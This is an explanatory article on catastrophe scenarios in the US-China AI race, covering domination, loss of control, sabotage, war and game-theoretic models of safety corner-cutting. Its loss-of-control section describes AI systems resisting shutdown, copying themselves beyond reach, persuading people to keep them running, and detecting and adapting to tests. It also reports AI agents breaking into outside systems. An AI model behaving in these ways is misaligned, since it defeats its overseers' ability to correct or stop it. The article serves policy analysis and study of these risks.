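# Catastrophe scenarios in the AI race between states: loss of control, sabotage and war

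## What are the scenarios, and what do they assume?

Catastrophe scenarios in the AI race between states describe how competition over advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly between the United States and China, could end in disaster for the competitors or for everyone. In most of them, states compete to build the most capable AI, and one comes close to a system far more intelligent than people. That state then keeps control of the system and dominates the others, or it loses control, or a rival acts to stop it and the conflict escalates. Nobody has built such a system, so each scenario is a series of conditional claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

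Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may lead to war, or humans may lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new, and they think it could be far worse.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A chess program is not AGI because it does only one task. A single system that could draft a contract, find the fault in a payroll program and design a drug trial, each as well as a good professional, would be much closer. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could do a decade of a national laboratory's research in a month. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might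 be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers say it already exists.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI. Suppose one generation of AI takes a year to build, and each generation builds the next in half the time. Four generations then arrive in under two years.

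A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014). The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes his definition, which refers to advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state would have such an advantage if it could disable all its rivals' silos, mobile launchers and submarines before any of them fired. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy, since the United States and Russia can each devastate the other but neither dominates.

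Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down advanced AI. For example, engineers would have lost control of a system if they ordered it to stop and copies of it kept running on machines they could not reach, whether or not the system was hostile to them.

The remaining terms, preventive and pre-emptive attack, come from the study of war. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by bombing a half-built reactor that could yield bomb material in five years. It makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike, for example by hitting bombers already taking on fuel and weapons. Writers on AI often blur the two. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describe attacks on unfinished AI projects as pre-emptive, though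 most of these would be preventive on the usual definitions. The distinction matters because a preventive attacker usually has time to try something else first and has weaker evidence that the danger is real.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines at sea give a state that ability even if its bases at home are destroyed. Under mutual assured destruction, two states could each destroy the other in this way, so neither dares to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position in the later Cold War. Deterrence may require much less than the threat of total destruction. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk losing a major city to do so.

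### From Bostrom to the strategy papers

Most elements of these scenarios come from Bostrom's book. Its abstract compares humanity facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, except that humans get to make the first move. *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of Bostrom's discussion of collaboration, lists what he thought developers would gain by avoiding a race between projects, including more safety, slower progress and less damage from conflict over the race itself.

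A decade later the argument became one about strategy, and at first it favored racing. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. He wanted the United States well ahead partly for safety, since a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to get the technology right. That October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

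Katzke and Futerman replied in December, accepting the premises behind the race but concluding that states should not race. They argued that if superintelligence would overwhelm any military, rivals have reason to attack the project building it, and the builders themselves have the most to fear from losing control of it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors were less sure where the danger lay. They weighed whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI, and whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

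Aschenbrenner and his critics both rely on the large assumption that superintelligence could be decisive. Someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the case for racing or much of the case against it.

### AI inside weapons is a different worry

Scholars of international relations have written far more about narrow AI, which works only within a specific domain, than about AGI. Their concerns include machines that leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis, states that let software make launch decisions, and adversaries who trick that software. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

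None of this requires superintelligence or a decisive lead, because a mediocre program in the wrong place would be enough. The usual remedy, a rule that a human must authorise any nuclear launch, would also do nothing about a research system that has escaped its developers' control. The two subjects are connected, though, because a race to AGI would also speed up the development of military AI, which Rendall and colleagues count among the ways a race makes war more likely.

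### The three branches and what each needs

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary of the 2025 paper, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's if it loses control. Rivals are at risk either way, so they have a motive to intervene before it is built.

The branches are not mutually exclusive. Katzke and Futerman treat war and loss of control as successive barriers that a state must get past to win. They add another barrier, a coup, which would be far more likely to succeed because a controlled superintelligence would give enormous domestic power to the company, project leader or security officials who commanded it. Rendall and colleagues list the scenarios from one competitor's point of view, so their "being overtaken" is the domination branch seen from the losing side.

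All the branches need superintelligence to be possible, and at least one state to be getting close to it. Beyond that their requirements differ. For one state to dominate the others:

1. The lead must open quickly. If AI improves military power only gradually, Katzke and Futerman argue, other states can build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see the result coming and interfere. Arriving a week early wins nothing by itself. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, stresses that what counts is the gap in capability.
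2. The lead must last. Spies took key information from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could close much of the gap at little cost, though China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with the same model.
3. The lead must defeat nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart such methods even against a superintelligence. Delaney adds that a nearly complete disarming strike could still leave dozens of warheads to fire back.
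4. The leader must choose to use its advantage. The ability to defeat a country is different from the ability to do so cheaply, and a state in the middle of explosive economic growth might prefer trade to subduing China.

The third requirement seems the hardest to meet and is also the hardest to test in advance. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about it to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies equally to people who are sure that superintelligence would win.

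For a state to lose control of what it has built:

1. The system must pursue aims that its makers did not intend. Developers may specify the wrong objective. They may also reward the right behaviour in training without knowing what aim lies behind it, and then see the system act differently once it is in use.
2. Those aims must conflict with human control. Power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so a system could resist shutdown without being hostile. Some writers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at good values by itself, which is a contested position in philosophy. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none.
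3. Developers must miss the problem or find it too late. Frontier models can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adapt their behaviour, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems.
4. The system must be able to prevail once people try to stop it, for instance by spreading copies of itself or by persuading people to leave it running.
5. The state must go ahead despite the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of rivalry between superpowers, makes the cost of losing control the key variable in whether a moratorium would serve a state's own interest.

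Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to be militarily decisive should consider loss of control more likely. A system that can overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers would, if it escaped control, threaten the state that built it. An advantage that large also suggests very fast improvement, which leaves little time to discover that the old methods of control have stopped working and to develop new ones. The inference seems right, but it applies only to those who accept the premise. If capability grows slowly, winning the race brings less of an advantage and this danger is smaller.

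For a rival's intervention to end in a great war:

1. The rival must see the project coming. Katzke and Futerman think concealment unlikely, because outsiders could monitor the project's energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms would be harder to catch.
2. It must believe that the project threatens it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. According to Delaney, more of the influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will scale that far.
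3. It must see no safer way out. A state that expects to copy or match the leader has less need to attack. Nor would one that trusted the leader to leave it alone, but Delaney finds it difficult to imagine a promise that would still bind a country once it had a decisive advantage.
4. It must be able to do enough damage. Sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to a rival's AI project, runs from covert tampering to strikes on data centres, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would suffice.
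5. It must prefer the risk of war to waiting. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless activity. They also point out that Washington accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be likelier if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.
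6. The victim must hit back, and neither side must stop in time. If the victim backs down, or the two negotiate, there is sabotage without a great war.

That scenario depends on many assumptions, and doubt about any one of them weakens it. War could come about with fewer. Nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments might each enter a crisis believing they would win. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a conflict could begin without anyone attacking a data centre.

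Katzke and Futerman use the same reasoning to ask when a state could race without a significant risk of war, and they find three possibilities. First, its nuclear-armed rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but they argue that there would then be no race to win. This doesn't follow on its own, since a government might want the technology for its own sake or fear that a rival will grasp its importance later. The argument depends on their assumption, which the case for racing shares, that states seek security and understand the stakes. Second, the state might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely to work. Third, its rivals might think their own chances of winning are good enough that an attack isn't worth the risk. That would require a very close race, with almost all resources going into capability and no time to spare for safety.

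## Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

American leaders say they are in a race with China over AI, but it is much less clear that either government is organising its efforts around building superintelligence. The difference matters for all the scenarios. Governments that compete to sell AI services and modernise their armies may behave like past rivals in aircraft or computers. They have much more reason to neglect safety or attack each other if they expect the first country to build superintelligence to dominate.

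### What American officials have said and done

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the plainest call for a race in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation of "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises Congress and cannot start such a programme itself.

The White House has since adopted the language of a race, but mostly for goals other than superintelligence. The AI Action Plan (July 2025) opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. It says the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits, so it proposes less regulation, faster permits for data centres and more exports to allies. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission that compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan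 Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI for science. This may well speed up AI research, but it isn't the AGI project the commission wanted.

CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that in September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing safety rules into law would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. All three were arguing against domestic regulation, and none of them said what winning would mean. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the US government thinks AI is risky, but that its leaders put technological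 competition first when the subject is China.

American statements have become harder to interpret because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses the term the same way, for software that armies already have. An American official who speaks of leading the world in super intelligence may mean only that American AI is the best. The phrase is therefore poor evidence that the government is trying to build superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

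Chip policy is better evidence, but it is mixed. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful though not top-tier AI chip, to approved Chinese buyers. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its rival the hardware to build one. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, through which Chinese firms had rented computing power in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's explanation that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also confirmed that China could still buy the H200. Together these decisions look like an attempt to stay ahead while still doing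 business with China, rather than an all-out race.

### What China appears to want

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that actors linked to the United States have mostly created the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race for it.

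China's public AI policy emphasizes adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Its main targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with cheap, capable models and without superintelligence.

China's AI development also lacks the secrecy of the nuclear race. During the Second World War, American physicists stopped publishing on fission, and the government hid entire towns. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, so anyone, including Americans, can run them. China's leaders would probably not allow this if they thought these models would decide who rules the world. The releases also make commercial sense, since a company that is behind can win users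 by giving its product away, and it may keep better models private. There are some signs of secrecy, however. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to China's wish to build its own chips. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If China's leaders believed that superintelligence was close and would be decisive, they would have good reason to buy every chip they could get. Buying so few is more consistent with a long industrial competition, though it could also reflect a fear that Washington would later cut off the supply.

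The signs that China is pursuing AGI or superintelligence come mostly from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the firm's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence was the ultimate aim. Officials have used similar terms. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The following month, the city of Beijing published measures to promote it.

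The ambition to build superintelligence exists in China, but there is little public evidence that the central government has put the state's resources behind it. This could change quickly. China's emphasis on applications may partly reflect a shortage of chips, since a government that cannot train the largest models has good reason to promote uses of smaller ones. China could also have a secret programme, though it would be hard to hide.

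### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one index of capability. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. But Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March, based on ratings from users who compare two models' answers side by side.

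Both can be right, because people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a cover letter may barely notice a difference that becomes large when a model has to work alone for hours on a difficult program. The harder tasks matter more for the catastrophe scenarios, because an intelligence explosion would depend on AI that could do research.

Neither measurement is strong evidence about strategy. Both are more than half a year old and cover only released models, and a company's best unreleased system could be well ahead of its public one. A developer may also have trained a model on questions like those in the test, and Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capability generally as imprecise and often inaccurate. Most of China's leading models have open weights and most of America's do not, so some of the measured gap may reflect different business practices.

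Having the best models is also only one way to lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He wants anyone who claims a lead to say what it lets one side do to the other, whether countermeasures would defeat it, and whether it would outlast the next release. He also cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. This is a crude measure because it leaves out how many chips each data centre holds, but it is a reason to doubt that China is about to overtake the United States.

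The size of the American lead in AI may make the race less stable. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country with no hope of catching up might give up or accept limits, but a lag of months encourages both sides to hurry.

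### Companies can race without their governments

Most of the people trying to build superintelligence work for companies, whose reasons for hurrying have little to do with national power. The company with the best model attracts the customers, investors and researchers it needs to train the next one. A company that slows down alone loses business to its competitors. Its leaders may also believe that falling behind would leave the technology to less careful companies. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

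Personal worry does not seem to be enough to overcome these pressures. Meta calls its AI division Superintelligence Labs. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In an essay published on 22 November 2026, VOA reports, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and he called for researchers to leave the "default path".

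Such companies can benefit politically from the rivalry with China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An executive may sincerely believe this, but a company seeking permits, subsidies and light regulation would say the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors went further in a 2026 paper, describing technology actors in its title as "power brokers" in the US-China race.

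For the scenarios of sabotage and war, it may matter little whether a government or a company started the project. A project is destabilising if rivals believe it could escape control or give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese leaders who saw a Californian company approaching superintelligence would have to assume that the US government could take it over, whatever its plans at the time. US leaders would assume the same about the Chinese government and a laboratory in Hangzhou.

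### How belief in a race can create one

A government's choice may depend on what it thinks its rival is doing. Suppose it assigns a value of 4 to both sides holding back, 3 to racing alone, 2 to both racing, and 1 to only the rival racing. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. Holding back then has an expected value of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The government does better by holding back only if *p* is above one half. Two governments with these preferences would both hold back if each trusted the other to do so, but without that trust they would both race. A false report that one side had started racing could be enough to make the other race too.

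The result changes if racing alone is worth 5. Racing then yields 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 1 + 3*p* from holding back, so the government races whatever it believes about its rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and CBS News quotes the trade expert Alex Capri using that term for the United States and China in February 2026. Which description fits depends on how much a government expects to gain from winning alone, especially on whether it thinks it could control what it built. In the first case reassurance can prevent a race, while in a prisoner's dilemma the two sides would need an enforceable agreement.

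The atomic bomb is a precedent for the first kind. American scientists pressed for a bomb because they feared a German one. Germany had given up on building one in time for the war, but Allied investigators established this only in late 1944, when the Manhattan Project was close to success. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred from this secrecy that the Americans were working on a weapon, and urged Stalin to do the same.

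The warning that talk of a race could start one describes a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead, which Americans might see as a margin of safety, could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might disrupt the American effort or move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The argument is plausible, but it does not show that the present fears are false, and a government that disbelieved in a real race would also make a serious mistake.

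### Amodei's proposal and the Chinese answer

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the speed of development, and that countries cooperate. But as Bauschard recounts, Amodei held that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they led projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he feared, China would take the lead and risk losing control of its AI, and if it kept control, it could dominate democracies militarily.

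On this view, a country's lead is a limited amount of time that it can use only once. If American companies were seven months ahead, they could delay by a total of seven months, and would then have to move at least as fast as their Chinese competitors to avoid falling behind. The uncertainty in the measurements matters because a lead of four months allows much less testing than one of fourteen. American companies would also have to agree among themselves to delay, or one of them would use the time to overtake the others.

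Amodei therefore wanted "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global governance of AI. Leia Wang told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls to slow down as an American effort to assert technological dominance. That view is understandable, because the essay called for caution on terms that would keep China behind. A Chinese official could reject those terms and still believe that AI is dangerous.

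Some Chinese officials and scientists take the danger seriously. In June 2026, Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said that countries must work together to keep it under human control. Yi Zeng, the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote that the hidden danger of human extinction was growing by the day. These statements weaken the claim that only Americans worry about the danger, but they don't prove that China would give up an advantage for safety.

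### The talks of 2026

The two governments have meanwhile begun talks on AI. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China announced that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm this. Teams led by Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held a first session in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their accounts were similar except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

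On 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings and lead to an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action. That would be a useful promise about AI in weapons, but it is hard to rely on. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

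Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi used the same meeting to call for closer coordination against AI risks. Three days earlier, Washington had announced the restrictions on remote access to chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. The governments seem willing to discuss accidents while competing as hard as before. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to engage China. She suggested to CBS News that the two sides start by sharing cybersecurity practices and keeping AI out of terrorists' hands. Matt Sheehan of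 Carnegie proposes that each country reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, an approach that requires less trust.

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement. AI agents from OpenAI broke into outside systems in 2026, and if agents did something similar to Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident. For the channel to help, the governments must first agree on what counts as an incident and who will answer. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would also have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, lists similar tasks and adds deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

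UDN gave 27 November as the date for the next session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as due that month and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

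## Why might a state risk losing control rather than fall behind?

A government might knowingly risk losing control of a superintelligence if it thought that holding back was more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to finish building one, and its officials put the chance of losing control at 10%. They also believe that if they stop, there is a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. Officials who consider these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, even though doing so also risks everyone else's lives.

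The choice depends on whether loss of control and domination are equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States stops, it faces a 2% risk that China loses control and an 18% risk that China dominates it. If loss of control is *k* times as bad as domination, stopping has an expected harm of 0.02*k* + 0.18, and going ahead has an expected harm of 0.1*k*. Going ahead is better only if *k* is below 2.25, so an official who thought loss of control three times as bad as domination would stop.

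*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that officials who cannot accept lagging behind a rival may tolerate a substantial risk of losing control, and it connects this reasoning with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The slogan means that defeat is worse than death, but officials could accept the risk if they thought defeat was nearly as bad and that holding back made it much more likely. Their belief about the likelihood is a judgement about the rival, and it can be mistaken. People also disagree about how bad defeat would be. When some of the atomic bomb's builders feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said, as Katzke and Futerman quote him, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind.

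According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states for risky technologies (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942 that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but physicists still worried about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. Germany, the rival that the bomb's builders had feared, had surrendered two months earlier. A programme begun because of a race can therefore keep taking risks after the race is over.

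### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can reduce safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

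A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, like the American officials in the example above. The spread of skill, μ, determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. If skills range from 0 to 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, and a weak team still loses. If they range from 0 to 0.1, the most reckless team will nearly always win.

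Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that developers may know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. We are looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would do better by changing only its own choice. If all teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, the effect is the same as adding ε to its skill, which then lies between ε and μ + ε. The team has exchanged the lowest slice of the range, where it would almost certainly lose, for a slice above μ, where it is sure to win. Each slice has a probability of ε/μ, so the team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected benefit of lowering safety is therefore ε*se*/μ.

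The cost is that the team might have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*. At equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least *ne*. With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5. Five teams each choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety. Extra teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

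Safety here depends only on the product of *n* and *e*, so the effect of a national AI project depends on how it changes enmity as well as the number of competitors. Merging five companies into two national projects would raise safety from 0.2 to 0.5 if enmity stayed at 1. But if enmity were 0.4 among the companies and 1 between the governments, safety would be 0.5 both before and after the merger.

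The paper by Armstrong and colleagues does not cover enmities above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory (literally "Better dead than Red"). For two teams with an enmity of 2, the same calculation gives a safety of 0.25.

### Why knowing more can be worse

The paper also considers what happens if each team knows its own skill, or if everyone knows everyone's. Both kinds of information increase the danger. These are the chances of disaster that its formulas give for some sample values:

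| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Spread of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, because it would hardly ever win otherwise. When everyone's skill is public, the danger depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must choose a safety level lower than the leader's level, *s*, by Δ. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up gives up if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* at Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only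 0.3.

The United States and China are probably closer to the case of public information, since anyone can compare their released models. They still should not hide everything from each other, because secrecy would make it harder to agree on limits, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, information about how capable the teams are increases the danger. An agreement needs information about what the teams are doing, and governments might be able to share some of that without revealing their best methods.

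The model also leaves out the option of not racing. In it, some team always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how careful to be.

### Choosing a slower pace

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In the model, one of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war. Two countries at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a country at the baseline pace has only a chance *x*, below one half, of beating one that accelerates.

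If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. If *c* is 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back.

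In this model, a country whose rival accelerates should always accelerate too, however large *c* is, because it faces the same danger either way. That is a strong assumption, and according to the report, changing it would change the game. If a second country's acceleration added to the danger, that country might prefer to hold back even after its rival had accelerated. The model also gives *B* a positive value, because the loser benefits from adopting the winner's AI. If the winner were expected to dominate the loser instead, *B* would be negative. With *B* at −10, the gain from accelerating rises to 5, and a danger that was large enough to restrain both countries may no longer be.

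Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each period until one develops AGI. In the meantime they earn returns from less advanced AI. If *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given period, countries that commit to a fixed pace can sustain mutual restraint if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Here *C* is what a country earns in each period when both hold back, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *c* at 1, the second bracket equals 1. *C* must then exceed *F* by at least 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, and by at least 1 when *p* is 0.5. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer, which is when it would matter most.

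Restraint is easier if each country responds to what the other has done. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If AGI is unlikely in any one period, this threat can work as long as the countries can detect cheating and both earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate. They may not earn more by holding back, since a country with better models will often sell more of them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cumulative dangers could create the conditions for cooperation.

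### A country that is behind may take more risk

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, two states learn about a technology over time, so waiting makes it safer. In each period, they can wait or deploy. If they deploy, they can choose the most powerful version they know how to build or a weaker one that they understand well enough to make safer.

If enmity is high and the lagging state has a reasonable chance of winning, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. Once it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble and can compete with a safer version or wait. A close race can then be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind for a gamble to work, it does better to wait, and the danger grows when it catches up.

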